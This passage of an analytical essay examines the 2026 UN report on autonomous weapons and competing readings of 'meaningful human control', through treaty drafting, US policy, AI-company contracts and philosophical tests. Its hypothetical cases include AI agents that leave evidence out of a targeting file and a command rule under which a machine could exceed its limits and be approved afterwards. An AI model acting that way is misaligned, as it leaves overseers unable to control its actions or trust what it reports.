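An earlier draft used the four terms in the second row, calling for the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. The December draft omitted this, as Human Rights Watch complained in January, but the terms were back by July. On 3 September the Chair told delegates that some of them did not regard the contested terms as agreed concepts in the law of armed conflict. According to the United Nations transcript, he kept the provision and added clarifications because so many others valued it. Human Rights Watch and the press then reported that the terms had been removed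 from the adopted version at the insistence of the United States and Russia.

Their removal weakens both the testing and the investigation readings. A test team tries to establish predictability and reliability before deployment. Traceability lets investigators work out afterwards which image and software version led to a strike. Explainability would help testers and investigators, and would also help an officer's judgement.

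Part of the testing duty survived. When the Chair presented the report a week later, he said that its risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring the weapon to be predictable, because a commander can understand that a weapon is erratic.

There was a reasonable legal argument for avoiding the word "predictable". Singapore pointed out in a related discussion that the legal test is based on the effects people expect and does not require perfect prediction. American policy requires rigorous testing, so the United States seems to object less to testing than to an international text that might make particular qualities of a weapon legal requirements.

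### Did negotiators delete human review of targets?

*US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's summary of a Washington Post report, says the US and Russian delegations removed a provision under which humans would have reviewed military targets identified by AI before an attack. The delegations reportedly spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, after UN staff had switched off the cameras and observers had left.

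No clause in the December draft creates a duty to review every target, and Human Rights Watch's list of what the July paragraph contained doesn't include one either. Such a duty would also be odd in a text that defines the weapons it covers as able to engage targets without human intervention.

IANS does not quote the deleted words, but the nearest match is a human's duty to assess legal obligations, which shared a clause with ethical considerations. On 3 September the Chair split one provision in two, separating its opening, which some delegations regarded as the crux, from the rest. If this was the clause about the chain of command, negotiators could afterwards have deleted the duty of assessment without changing the wording about the chain. If they did delete that duty, the text lost its main support for the informed-judgement reading. Even before the deletion, the drafts had never required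 an officer to check each target.

The final report may narrow the applicable law less than Human Rights Watch's account suggests. Human Rights Watch says the report refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered all international law. But the Chair described the control requirement as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway had said that similar American wording seemed to mean much the same as the broader phrase, and would include human rights law so far as it applies in war.

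### Which weapons the report covers

Paragraph 25 of the report characterises autonomous weapons by what a system "is capable of" doing. Just before adoption, the Chair said for the record that the purpose a system was designed for and its primary function don't matter, according to the United Nations transcript. On a plain reading, a Patriot battery would count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew fires manually, because it also has an auto-fire mode. That is sensible, given how a Patriot crew came to shoot down an American aircraft in 2003.

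The Chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". A particular enemy formation counts as a specific group if personnel have identified it themselves. The exception does not apply if they have chosen only a class, such as rocket lorries, and the system decides which lorries to attack. This partly answers the old question of how many objects one human decision can cover, because a commander can decide about a group he has identified but not, in the same sense, about every object that might match a description.

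In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari shows that the wording leaves other questions open. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, while the final one covers weapons and components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and a distant launcher may fire. Sari argues that, on a literal reading, a sensor or an analytical program could become part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute to targeting. Software that recommends targets might then need a legal weapon review, at least when it feeds such a network. He doubts that anyone can tell whether states intended this.

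### Türkiye's statement and the November decision

Shortly before the report's adoption, Türkiye recorded its understanding that references to "control and human judgement" set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It said that provisions with the word "must" bind each state only as far as its own obligations already do. It also understood the rule on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand.

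Norway would agree with Türkiye that the text does not require constant control, but the two differ on what people must do instead. Türkiye's understanding lets a state say that it exercised control when it set the parameters, and adds no duty to reassess them.

Russia has left even more to national choice. Its delegate called human control important and said states should decide its forms and methods for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the Group's session. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. China welcomed the report and asked for a next mandate everyone could accept, but did not say which kind of control it favours.

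European states were divided over wording but mostly accepted the compromise. France was willing to accept the Chair's draft of 3 September, Switzerland called it a minimum, and Belgium said it could only be strengthened from there. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. It also warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" might undermine the law.

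The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in November to decide what to do with the report. By then the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, and Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. On 21 November the conference instead gave the Group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will decide on its legal form once they have drafted it.

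The word "elaborate" is usefully ambiguous. It can introduce a treaty negotiation, as it did in 2019 when the UN General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, which states adopted five years later. But that mandate named a convention, and an "instrument" may also be a political declaration. Austria can therefore treat the coming sessions as work on a treaty while the United States treats them as work on voluntary norms. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for "meaningful human control".

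### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American version of the phrase appears in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats stress that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level may vary between systems, missions and even the functions of a single weapon. For example, according to the Lieber Institute, a defence against drones may need less human input at the time of use than a munition that circles over a city looking for targets.

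The standard applies to what the weapon allows people to do. A system that shows an officer the evidence and lets him refuse a strike would allow him to exercise judgement, even if he approved every strike without reading the evidence. The informed-judgement reading would require him to exercise that judgement.

The directive is much more definite about testing than about judgement. It requires verification, validation, realistic trials and legal reviews, but leaves the level of judgement to whoever decides what is appropriate. In practice, this favours the testing reading, because a programme manager can more easily show that a trial took place than that an operator's judgement was sufficient. The American delegation in Geneva also relies on accountability, which it says always stays with people. An official could cite the directive and the delegation's statements to support any of the three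 readings.

Missile defence is a good reason for flexibility, and the United States also fears that fixed rules would mainly restrain countries that obey them. But a flexible policy could still set minimums, with different ones for missiles, vehicles and people. In their Lieber Institute analysis, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani doubt that the standard will hold up in a long war with many AI-generated targets. They want minimum review protocols, more explainable systems and stricter requirements for riskier functions.

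President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The Pentagon had not released a revised version by late September, so the 2023 text was still the public standard. The revision could define "appropriate" more closely, or it could keep the phrase unchanged and make weapons easier to approve. The testing and approval procedures are the most useful parts to check first because they have definite content.

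### What the AI companies' contracts require

AI companies can also set conditions for human control when they sell to a military. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out over such conditions. The Pentagon resisted additional contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and insisted on access for "any lawful use". It then reached an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

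A restriction on fully autonomous weapons keeps a person in the decision but doesn't require that person to be informed. It would permit an officer to approve 1,000 AI recommendations in a day without reading them, because the officer would not be operating a fully autonomous weapon. According to IANS, the Washington Post reported that American forces relied partly on an Anthropic chatbot to pick out almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Helping to identify targets is decision support, so a clause about fully autonomous weapons would not cover it as long as people approved the strikes.

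The reading that such a restriction supports depends on the reason for it. A company that thinks its models aren't reliable enough to select targets unaided is relying on the testing reading, and better test results would remove its objection. They would not remove the objection of a company that thinks a person should decide whom to kill however reliable the software becomes, because that company is relying on informed judgement or on dignity. Two companies could sign the same clause for different reasons and disagree a year later about whether to renew it.

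A clause permitting "any lawful use" leaves the question of human control to the law, and lawyers disagree about what the law requires. The ICRC says a commander may not launch an attack solely on the basis of a system's output. On that view, the clause would already rule out approving strikes without reviewing them. Lena Trabucco holds that the law does not explicitly require human control. On her view, the clause would permit a well-tested autonomous weapon that complied with the rules on targeting. The clause therefore supports whichever reading the military's lawyers adopt, and a company that agrees to it has little say in that choice.

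The reference to existing policy in OpenAI's agreement is less specific than it seems, because the main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate levels of human judgment rather than control. In Geneva, American diplomats have refused to accept "human control" as a standard. If the contract limits autonomous weapons only where policy requires human control, the two sides could disagree about whether policy ever does. The clearest duties the contract could take from the directive are again those on testing and review.

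A contract can also refer either to the directive as it stood when the parties signed, so that the company knows the standard it agreed to, or to whatever policy is in force at the time of use. If it refers to the policy in force, a revision of the kind that Trump ordered could change what the contract permits without any change to its wording. A clause that named the required act would avoid this problem. For example, it could require an officer to examine a second source before approving a strike on a person. The company would then have to find out whether officers did so, which is hard when the records are secret.

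### Is the ambiguity worth it?

Diplomats often leave a phrase open on purpose. The usual defence is that a text everybody can sign is better than no text, and that later talks can make it more precise. The Group looked for "formulations capable of bringing different approaches together", according to In den Bosch. France said that states could refine the elements in future work. Under a consensus rule, Russia or the United States could have blocked the whole report over a single definition.

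The defence is partly right here. The Group agreed for the first time on which weapons it was discussing, and the Chair settled several doubtful cases on the record. The drafting also exposed disagreements. Israel had to say publicly that it counts design and planning as forms of human judgement, and Norway had to say why it thinks a decision before activation may not be enough. The debates reveal much more about these positions than the adopted wording does.

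Sari's title, "Consensus Without Agreement?", raises the opposing charge. A government can announce that it accepts human control, and its critics can welcome the announcement, without either side knowing whether an officer must be able to recall the drone when refugees enter the valley. If two allied armies share the drone, they may discover during the operation that they disagree. One lets it fly until dusk because the noon assessment was sound, while the other expects somebody to be watching.

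A requirement for "timely" deactivation is vague, but practice can narrow it. Armies can compare how quickly they can stop different weapons, and after some years an hour's delay may look indefensible. Practice will do much less to settle whether a thorough test excuses an army from reassessing an attack, because each side of that dispute will count its own conduct as compliance.

The measures on control and human judgement left open whether states must take all of them. The ICRC said in the September debate that all of them are necessary for autonomous weapons, though the details will vary. Canada denied that they are cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to call them measures that states can use "where appropriate". Norway praised the Chair's introductory wording as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. If the measures are cumulative, a state has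 to test the weapon, limit it and have a person assess the attack, and the three readings hardly conflict. If states can choose among the measures, a state can choose only testing and call that control.

Leaving the phrase ambiguous was defensible in a report that binds nobody and keeps the talks going. It would be a poor choice in the instrument that the Group is to draft by 2028, especially if states make it binding. States could remove much of the ambiguity by adding one sentence on whether testing a weapon before deployment ever removes the duty to reassess an attack when circumstances change. They would not have to agree on a number of minutes or an error rate. Some states might refuse to sign, but those that signed would know what they had agreed to.

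## The three readings applied to the same cases

Whether a good test can replace a fresh assessment matters more for a drone over a town than for a ship under missile attack. Four cases with fixed facts make the three readings easier to compare.

A warship on the open sea has a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. An officer checked for other ships and aircraft before switching it on. The navy tested the gun thoroughly against missiles of this kind, and the gun saves its radar data. Once a missile appears, the crew has a few seconds to react.

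The headquarters that receives 1,000 recommendations a day, 100 of them bad, has three officers on duty around the clock. They see only the data the software used. The army measured the error rate at 10% and fielded the software anyway. Each night, staff with new sources examine a sample of the day's strikes, and the commander suspends whatever type of record caused most of the errors.

A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, takes off at noon. For six hours it searches for enemy air-defence radars in a square ten kilometres across that contains a few villages. In trials, it recognised these radars reliably. Nobody can call it back, and it transmits nothing before it explodes.

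AI agents read patrol reports and intercepted calls and write a two-page file on each proposed target. An officer has half an hour to review each file and full authority to reject the target, but sees only the file. The army tested the agents two months ago, and the agents have been adding to their memory since then. The system stores every source the agents open.

| Case | Informed judgement | Testing | Investigation |
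|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | yes, if switching it on is the decision that counts | yes | yes, over later engagements |
| Headquarters | no: little time and no second source | no: the army predicted the errors but did not limit them | yes, over later strikes |
| Loitering munition | no: the noon assessment goes out of date | yes: it attacks only enemy radars in the square | no: it leaves only wreckage to examine |
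| AI agents | no: the agents chose what the officer sees | no: their memory has changed since the test | partly: investigators can find what the agents left out, but perhaps not why |

The ship's gun is the only case that can satisfy all three readings. The officer who switches it on can be confident that whatever it shoots at will be a missile. The officer who launches the munition at noon also makes a decision, but can't know where the radars will be at five or who will be standing next to them. The munition still satisfies the testing reading, because trials and limits establish what it will attack.

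The headquarters meets the standard of meaningful human control only under the investigation reading, and the munition only under the testing reading. A ministry that owns both can therefore defend each of them, but only by using a different reading for each.

The officer with the agents' file looks most like a person in control, with plenty of time and the power to say no. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns that a person's involvement guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Scale is still a problem here, even though the pace is manageable. If the agents read 4,000 messages to write two pages, the officer can study those pages in half an hour but can't find a message the agents wrongly left out in that time.

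### What control is for

People who disagree about these verdicts may want control for different reasons. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini list three roles people must play for their control to be meaningful. A "fail-safe actor" keeps a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. An "accountability attractor" meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. A "moral agency enactor" ensures that a moral agent, not an artefact, makes decisions about people's lives.

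Control under each reading helps to prevent failures. Trials expose the common ones, investigations stop some from recurring, and a reviewer may catch one that nobody has seen before. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person involved because machines make different mistakes from people. In tests designed to fool them, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A machine that errs less often than soldiers may still make a mistake that any soldier would have avoided. This is a good argument for adding a person who looks at the target itself, but it is weak if the person looks only at the machine's label, because people in experiments often accepted wrong labels.

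Accountability requires somebody who knew enough before the strike and an investigation that can prove it afterwards. Test results can also help by showing what a commander knew. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the idea that a state could make up for missing criminal responsibility by paying for all the damage. Compensation repairs a loss but does not establish, as a conviction does, that a particular person did wrong.

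Only the informed-judgement reading reliably keeps a moral agent in the decision. The philosopher Susanne Burri doubts that this matters and argues that a robot following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she reduces the choice between killing and sparing someone to a check on whether the target is legitimate. The lion comparison also leaves out the people who send the robot, who have no counterpart in the lion's case. An army that launches a weapon can show more or less respect for the people it may kill.

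A moral agent can sometimes decide before the weapon assigns individual targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that a person who fires a salvo at one particular line of enemy tanks has chosen those targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They are much more doubtful about a missile that searches a defined area for whatever targets are there. The purpose of having a moral agent decide doesn't arise for the ship, but it does for the munition, because an air-defence radar often has a crew.

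### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions for control that don't mention when a person has to act. They started from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone on a powerful drug may not respond to reasons, while a brainwashed person acts on a process that isn't their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the same idea to people and machines working together.

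The *tracking* condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts in its environment. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Tracking depends on what would happen in other circumstances as well as on what does happen. A stopped clock may show the right time, but it doesn't track the time, because it would show the same thing an hour later. Similarly, a munition that destroys a radar in an empty field isn't tracking the absence of civilians if it would still have attacked had there been a school next door.

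*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) splits the condition into world-tracking (representing the relevant facts accurately enough for the task) and reason-tracking (responding to the values, purposes and changing instructions of the people responsible). This distinction helps locate the munition's problem.

| What might happen after noon | What the munition would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No enemy radar transmits | keep circling | tracks the facts |
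| A civilian weather radar transmits | ignore it, if the trials were right | tracks the facts |
| The enemy parks a radar beside a school at three | attack | misses a fact, and so a reason to hold fire |
| The two sides agree a ceasefire at four | attack | cannot receive the new instruction |

Better sensors might deal with the school but not with the ceasefire. Another solution is to change the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a self-driving car that can't cope safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists out. Similarly, using the munition on an uninhabited island would avoid the problem of the school. Dealing with the ceasefire requires a way to recall the munition, or a search so short that a ceasefire is unlikely to begin during it. Under the theory, users set a reasonable threshold for how unlikely that must be.

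It also matters which reasons count. Suppose a commander knows about the school and wants the radar destroyed regardless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the munition tracks her reasons, bad as they are, and that the strike is a deliberate crime under human control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter view, on which a system must respond to the reasons that ought to move its user, not just to those that do. The munition fails that requirement. On the looser view, a ruthless commander controls a weapon that a conscientious one doesn't. This result is odd but seems right, since the ruthless commander gets what she wants, and it shows that control alone doesn't make a strike acceptable.

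Tracing can fail even when somebody knows every relevant fact. Suppose the munition's engineer knows that it can't detect a school but assumes the commander will deal with that. The commander accepts responsibility for the munition but believes it avoids populated places. Tracing requires one person who both understands the munition and accepts responsibility for it, and neither of them does both. Better training for the commander would close the gap. Tracing differs from investigation after a strike because someone has to meet both requirements beforehand.

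Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*), objects that people control many things that don't track moral reasons. In his example, a smart thermostat cools an office because its owner is wearing a thick sweater, even though a visiting colleague may fall ill in the cold. Wood says the owner controls the thermostat and has simply forgotten the colleague. He adds that the law doesn't expect weapons to track reasons.

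The legal point is fair, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition applies to the people and the machine together. An owner who can change the temperature setting when the colleague arrives is part of a system that responds to reasons. Wood also considers an owner who can change it only early in the morning. That owner may be to blame for forgetting, but if he remembers at three o'clock he can do nothing, so it is hard to say he controls the afternoon's temperature.

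An army can meet the tracking condition by setting limits in advance, as the testing reading suggests, or by having an officer who watches and can intervene, as the informed-judgement reading requires. The conditions therefore specify what control must achieve, but not which of these methods an army must use.

They also expose a weakness in the agents' file. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a system can track nearby reasons perfectly while failing to track more distant ones. Agents ordered to find evidence of rocket lorries near a river may do so perfectly but leave out a report that families are sheltering there, because the order didn't mention families. They have followed the order but not the commander's purpose of stopping the rockets without killing the people nearby.

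### One reading, all three, or a choice by context

If any one reading is enough, the one that takes the least work will tend to set the standard. At the headquarters, half-hour reviews of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work a day, and reviewing a sample of 50 strikes each night takes 400. Opening an investigation only when somebody alleges a crime takes almost no staff time on most days. A ministry under pressure to save staff would argue that this counts as investigation and therefore as control.

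Requiring armies to satisfy all three readings may rule out some existing defences. Wood calls the demand for control over "individual attacks" a ban in disguise, because missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles from rockets often can't wait for a person. He also thinks the demand could rule out a weapon that scatters several warheads, if each hit counts as an attack. But he notes that an attack in the legal sense can be a larger effort with many strikes. If everything the ship's gun does after activation is one attack, the gun can satisfy all three readings. States would then have to say how long one activation can last; otherwise, the munition's six hours would also count as one attack.

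Letting the requirements vary with context avoids both problems, but somebody has to judge the context. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose if-then rules that take account of the mission and the target, the surroundings, and how the weapon works. The rules assign one of five levels of control:

1. a person selects the target and starts the attack;
2. a program suggests targets and a person chooses;
3. a program selects targets and a person must approve each one;
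4. a program attacks while a person supervises and can stop it;
5. a program attacks by itself, within goals that people set earlier.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states could allow less control only by agreeing on an exception. The ship's gun might qualify for level 4. The loitering munition is at level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini reject unless the munition's search area and time are so limited that a person has in effect chosen the target. They worry about Israel's Harpy NG, which can search for radars for up to nine hours, because an enemy may move a radar close to a school or hospital in that time.

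The levels fit the case of the AI agents badly because they classify control by who selects the target and ignore who selects the evidence. If the officer reads the file, picks the target and orders the strike, the case looks like level 1, even though the agents decided what he would know. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want systems to give operators understandable information and reasons, but these would help here only if they covered what the agents left out.

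The proposed default has a clear advantage, because once states had adopted it, the strict rule would stay in force whenever they disagreed about a new weapon. But states would have to agree on the default first, and in Geneva a few of them can block agreement.

Armed forces sometimes choose strict control without a treaty. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, which the rules of engagement for Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version with laser guidance, so that a person could choose the target. This is encouraging, but a government can also relax its own rules of engagement.

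*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* treats the elements of control as connected. Awareness of the weapon and its surroundings informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Awareness and those limits make prediction possible, and all of these support accountability. If that is right, an army that drops one element may also weaken others it meant to rely on.

### The argument for substitution

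A ministry that wants to replace one form of control with another needs an argument like this.

1. An army needs a form of control only for the results it brings.
2. In this case, another form of control would bring the same results.
3. The other form would still do so if the army dropped the original one.
4. So the army may drop the original one.

If the purpose of control is to prevent failures, the most doubtful claim is that testing achieves the same results as informed judgement. This is plausible for the ship, where trials can cover almost everything the gun will meet. It fails for the munition, because no trial can show where the enemy will park a radar at a given time. The question is factual, and better evidence could justify replacing judgement with testing in one case and rule it out in another.

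The third premise fails for accountability. An army that stops requiring informed judgement removes the knowledge and choice that make blame fair, so its investigators will keep finding officers they can't fairly punish. They can still blame a commander who knew the software's error rate, but he can know it only if somebody measured it and told him.

The first premise fails when the aim is to keep a moral agent in the decision, because people with this aim don't hold it for the sake of results. Similarly, an apology that a secretary composes and signs may be better written than the offender's own, but it isn't the offender's apology. As with the dignity argument, a reader who thinks only results matter won't be persuaded.

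When a points system combines the three readings into one total, a high score on one can hide a low score on another. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score human control over cyber weapons that choose their own targets. Understanding the weapon and predicting its behaviour each count for 25% of the score, the ability to override it counts for 30%, and time to intervene and the ability to audit it afterwards count for 10% each. Understanding and prediction resemble the testing reading, override and time resemble informed judgement, and audit resembles investigation.

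In one of their examples the pass mark is 0.875, and the override score should be at least 0.93. A weapon with perfect scores elsewhere but only 0.60 for override gets

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88,

so it passes. Nayak and colleagues point this out themselves and say that users must check each part as well as the total. By the same arithmetic, a weapon that keeps no records at all could score 0.90. The weights are only illustrative, but most weighted totals let strength in one part make up for weakness in another.

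### Would another term help?

The United States has told the UN that a focus on "control" would "obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges", the Lieber Institute reports. Three works from 2026 replace or reinterpret the phrase "meaningful human control". The munition can be used to test them. An officer launched it properly at noon, and at three it is about to strike a radar beside a school. A proposal that removes the ambiguity should settle whether that strike is under human control.

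Holland Michel (2026) suggests "mindful human control" in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*. A mindful user is "present, conscious, and undistracted", and notices when bias, tiredness or missing information might distort a decision. A weapon's interface could make the user confirm through another source that no civilians are near the target. After a strike that harmed civilians, investigators could ask whether the user was attentive and whether he trusted or dismissed the AI uncritically.

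The term "mindful" removes much of the ambiguity by choosing the informed-judgement reading, since an engineer's careful work months earlier doesn't make an absent officer mindful. But the term doesn't specify when the officer has to be mindful. If the officer must be mindful when the munition strikes, the munition doesn't meet the requirement. Neither does the ship's gun, because Holland Michel says it is impossible to rush a mindful act. If being mindful at activation is enough, the ship's gun meets the requirement, but an officer who thought hard at noon can claim to have controlled the strike at three.

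An officer also needs evidence, however attentive he is. An attentive officer with the agents' file might at least realise that he doesn't know what they left out, and ask, but a tired officer late in a shift may not do even that.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command. They define control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and object that enemy jamming can make such oversight impossible and that requiring it sacrifices the speed of autonomous systems. They prefer the way many Western armies say they command subordinates. The commander states the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate, here a machine, works out how to achieve the purpose. The army tests and certifies the machine beforehand, and accountability rests on the unit's whole system of controls more than on one operator.

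In one example, a driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message hasn't got through, and takes the detour. The commander later approves the detour.

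Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. But if the machine were the munition and the limit were the edge of its square, the same rule might let it strike a radar outside the square and get approval afterwards, when the only decision left would be whether to defend the strike.

The term "command" moves the ambiguity to the commander's intent. The officer surely intended to destroy radars without hitting schools, so the strike at three goes against his intent but stays within every limit he set. With human subordinates, commanders rely on shared experience to settle such conflicts. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't take part in mutual trust, and rely instead on confidence in its tested behaviour. For the munition, meaningful human command therefore comes close to the testing reading, with some approval after the event.

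Wood keeps the phrase "meaningful human control" and argues that people can establish it entirely before launch. For example, a weapon that can't tell tanks from bulldozers can be used against tanks at night, when farmers and builders are at home. He says such a weapon extends its user's will. Decision-support software often does the opposite, because people who defer to its recommendations hand over their will to it. On this account, people may control a munition they can't recall, and headquarters officers who approve every strike may lack control if they defer to software.

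Wood's account of the munition depends on what people are supposed to control. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the weapon, though not where the bullets land, and is grossly negligent. By the same reasoning, the officer controlled the munition at three o'clock and may have taken an unlawful risk. That answer is definite, but it concerns control over the weapon, whereas Article 36 asked for control over attacks. On this account, careful and reckless launches can both count as controlled, so the law of precautions has to distinguish them. Wood accepts much of this, since he says control doesn't by itself make a weapon's use permissible.

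His distinction also depends on how people use a system more than on its type. An officer who launches the munition with whatever settings the screen suggests also hands over his will, while a commander may be extending his own will by carefully setting the headquarters' criteria. Wood agrees that some decision-support systems leave people's judgement intact. To classify a case, an inspector would have to find out whether somebody thought about the strike and how long beforehand, then decide whether that was close enough to the strike.
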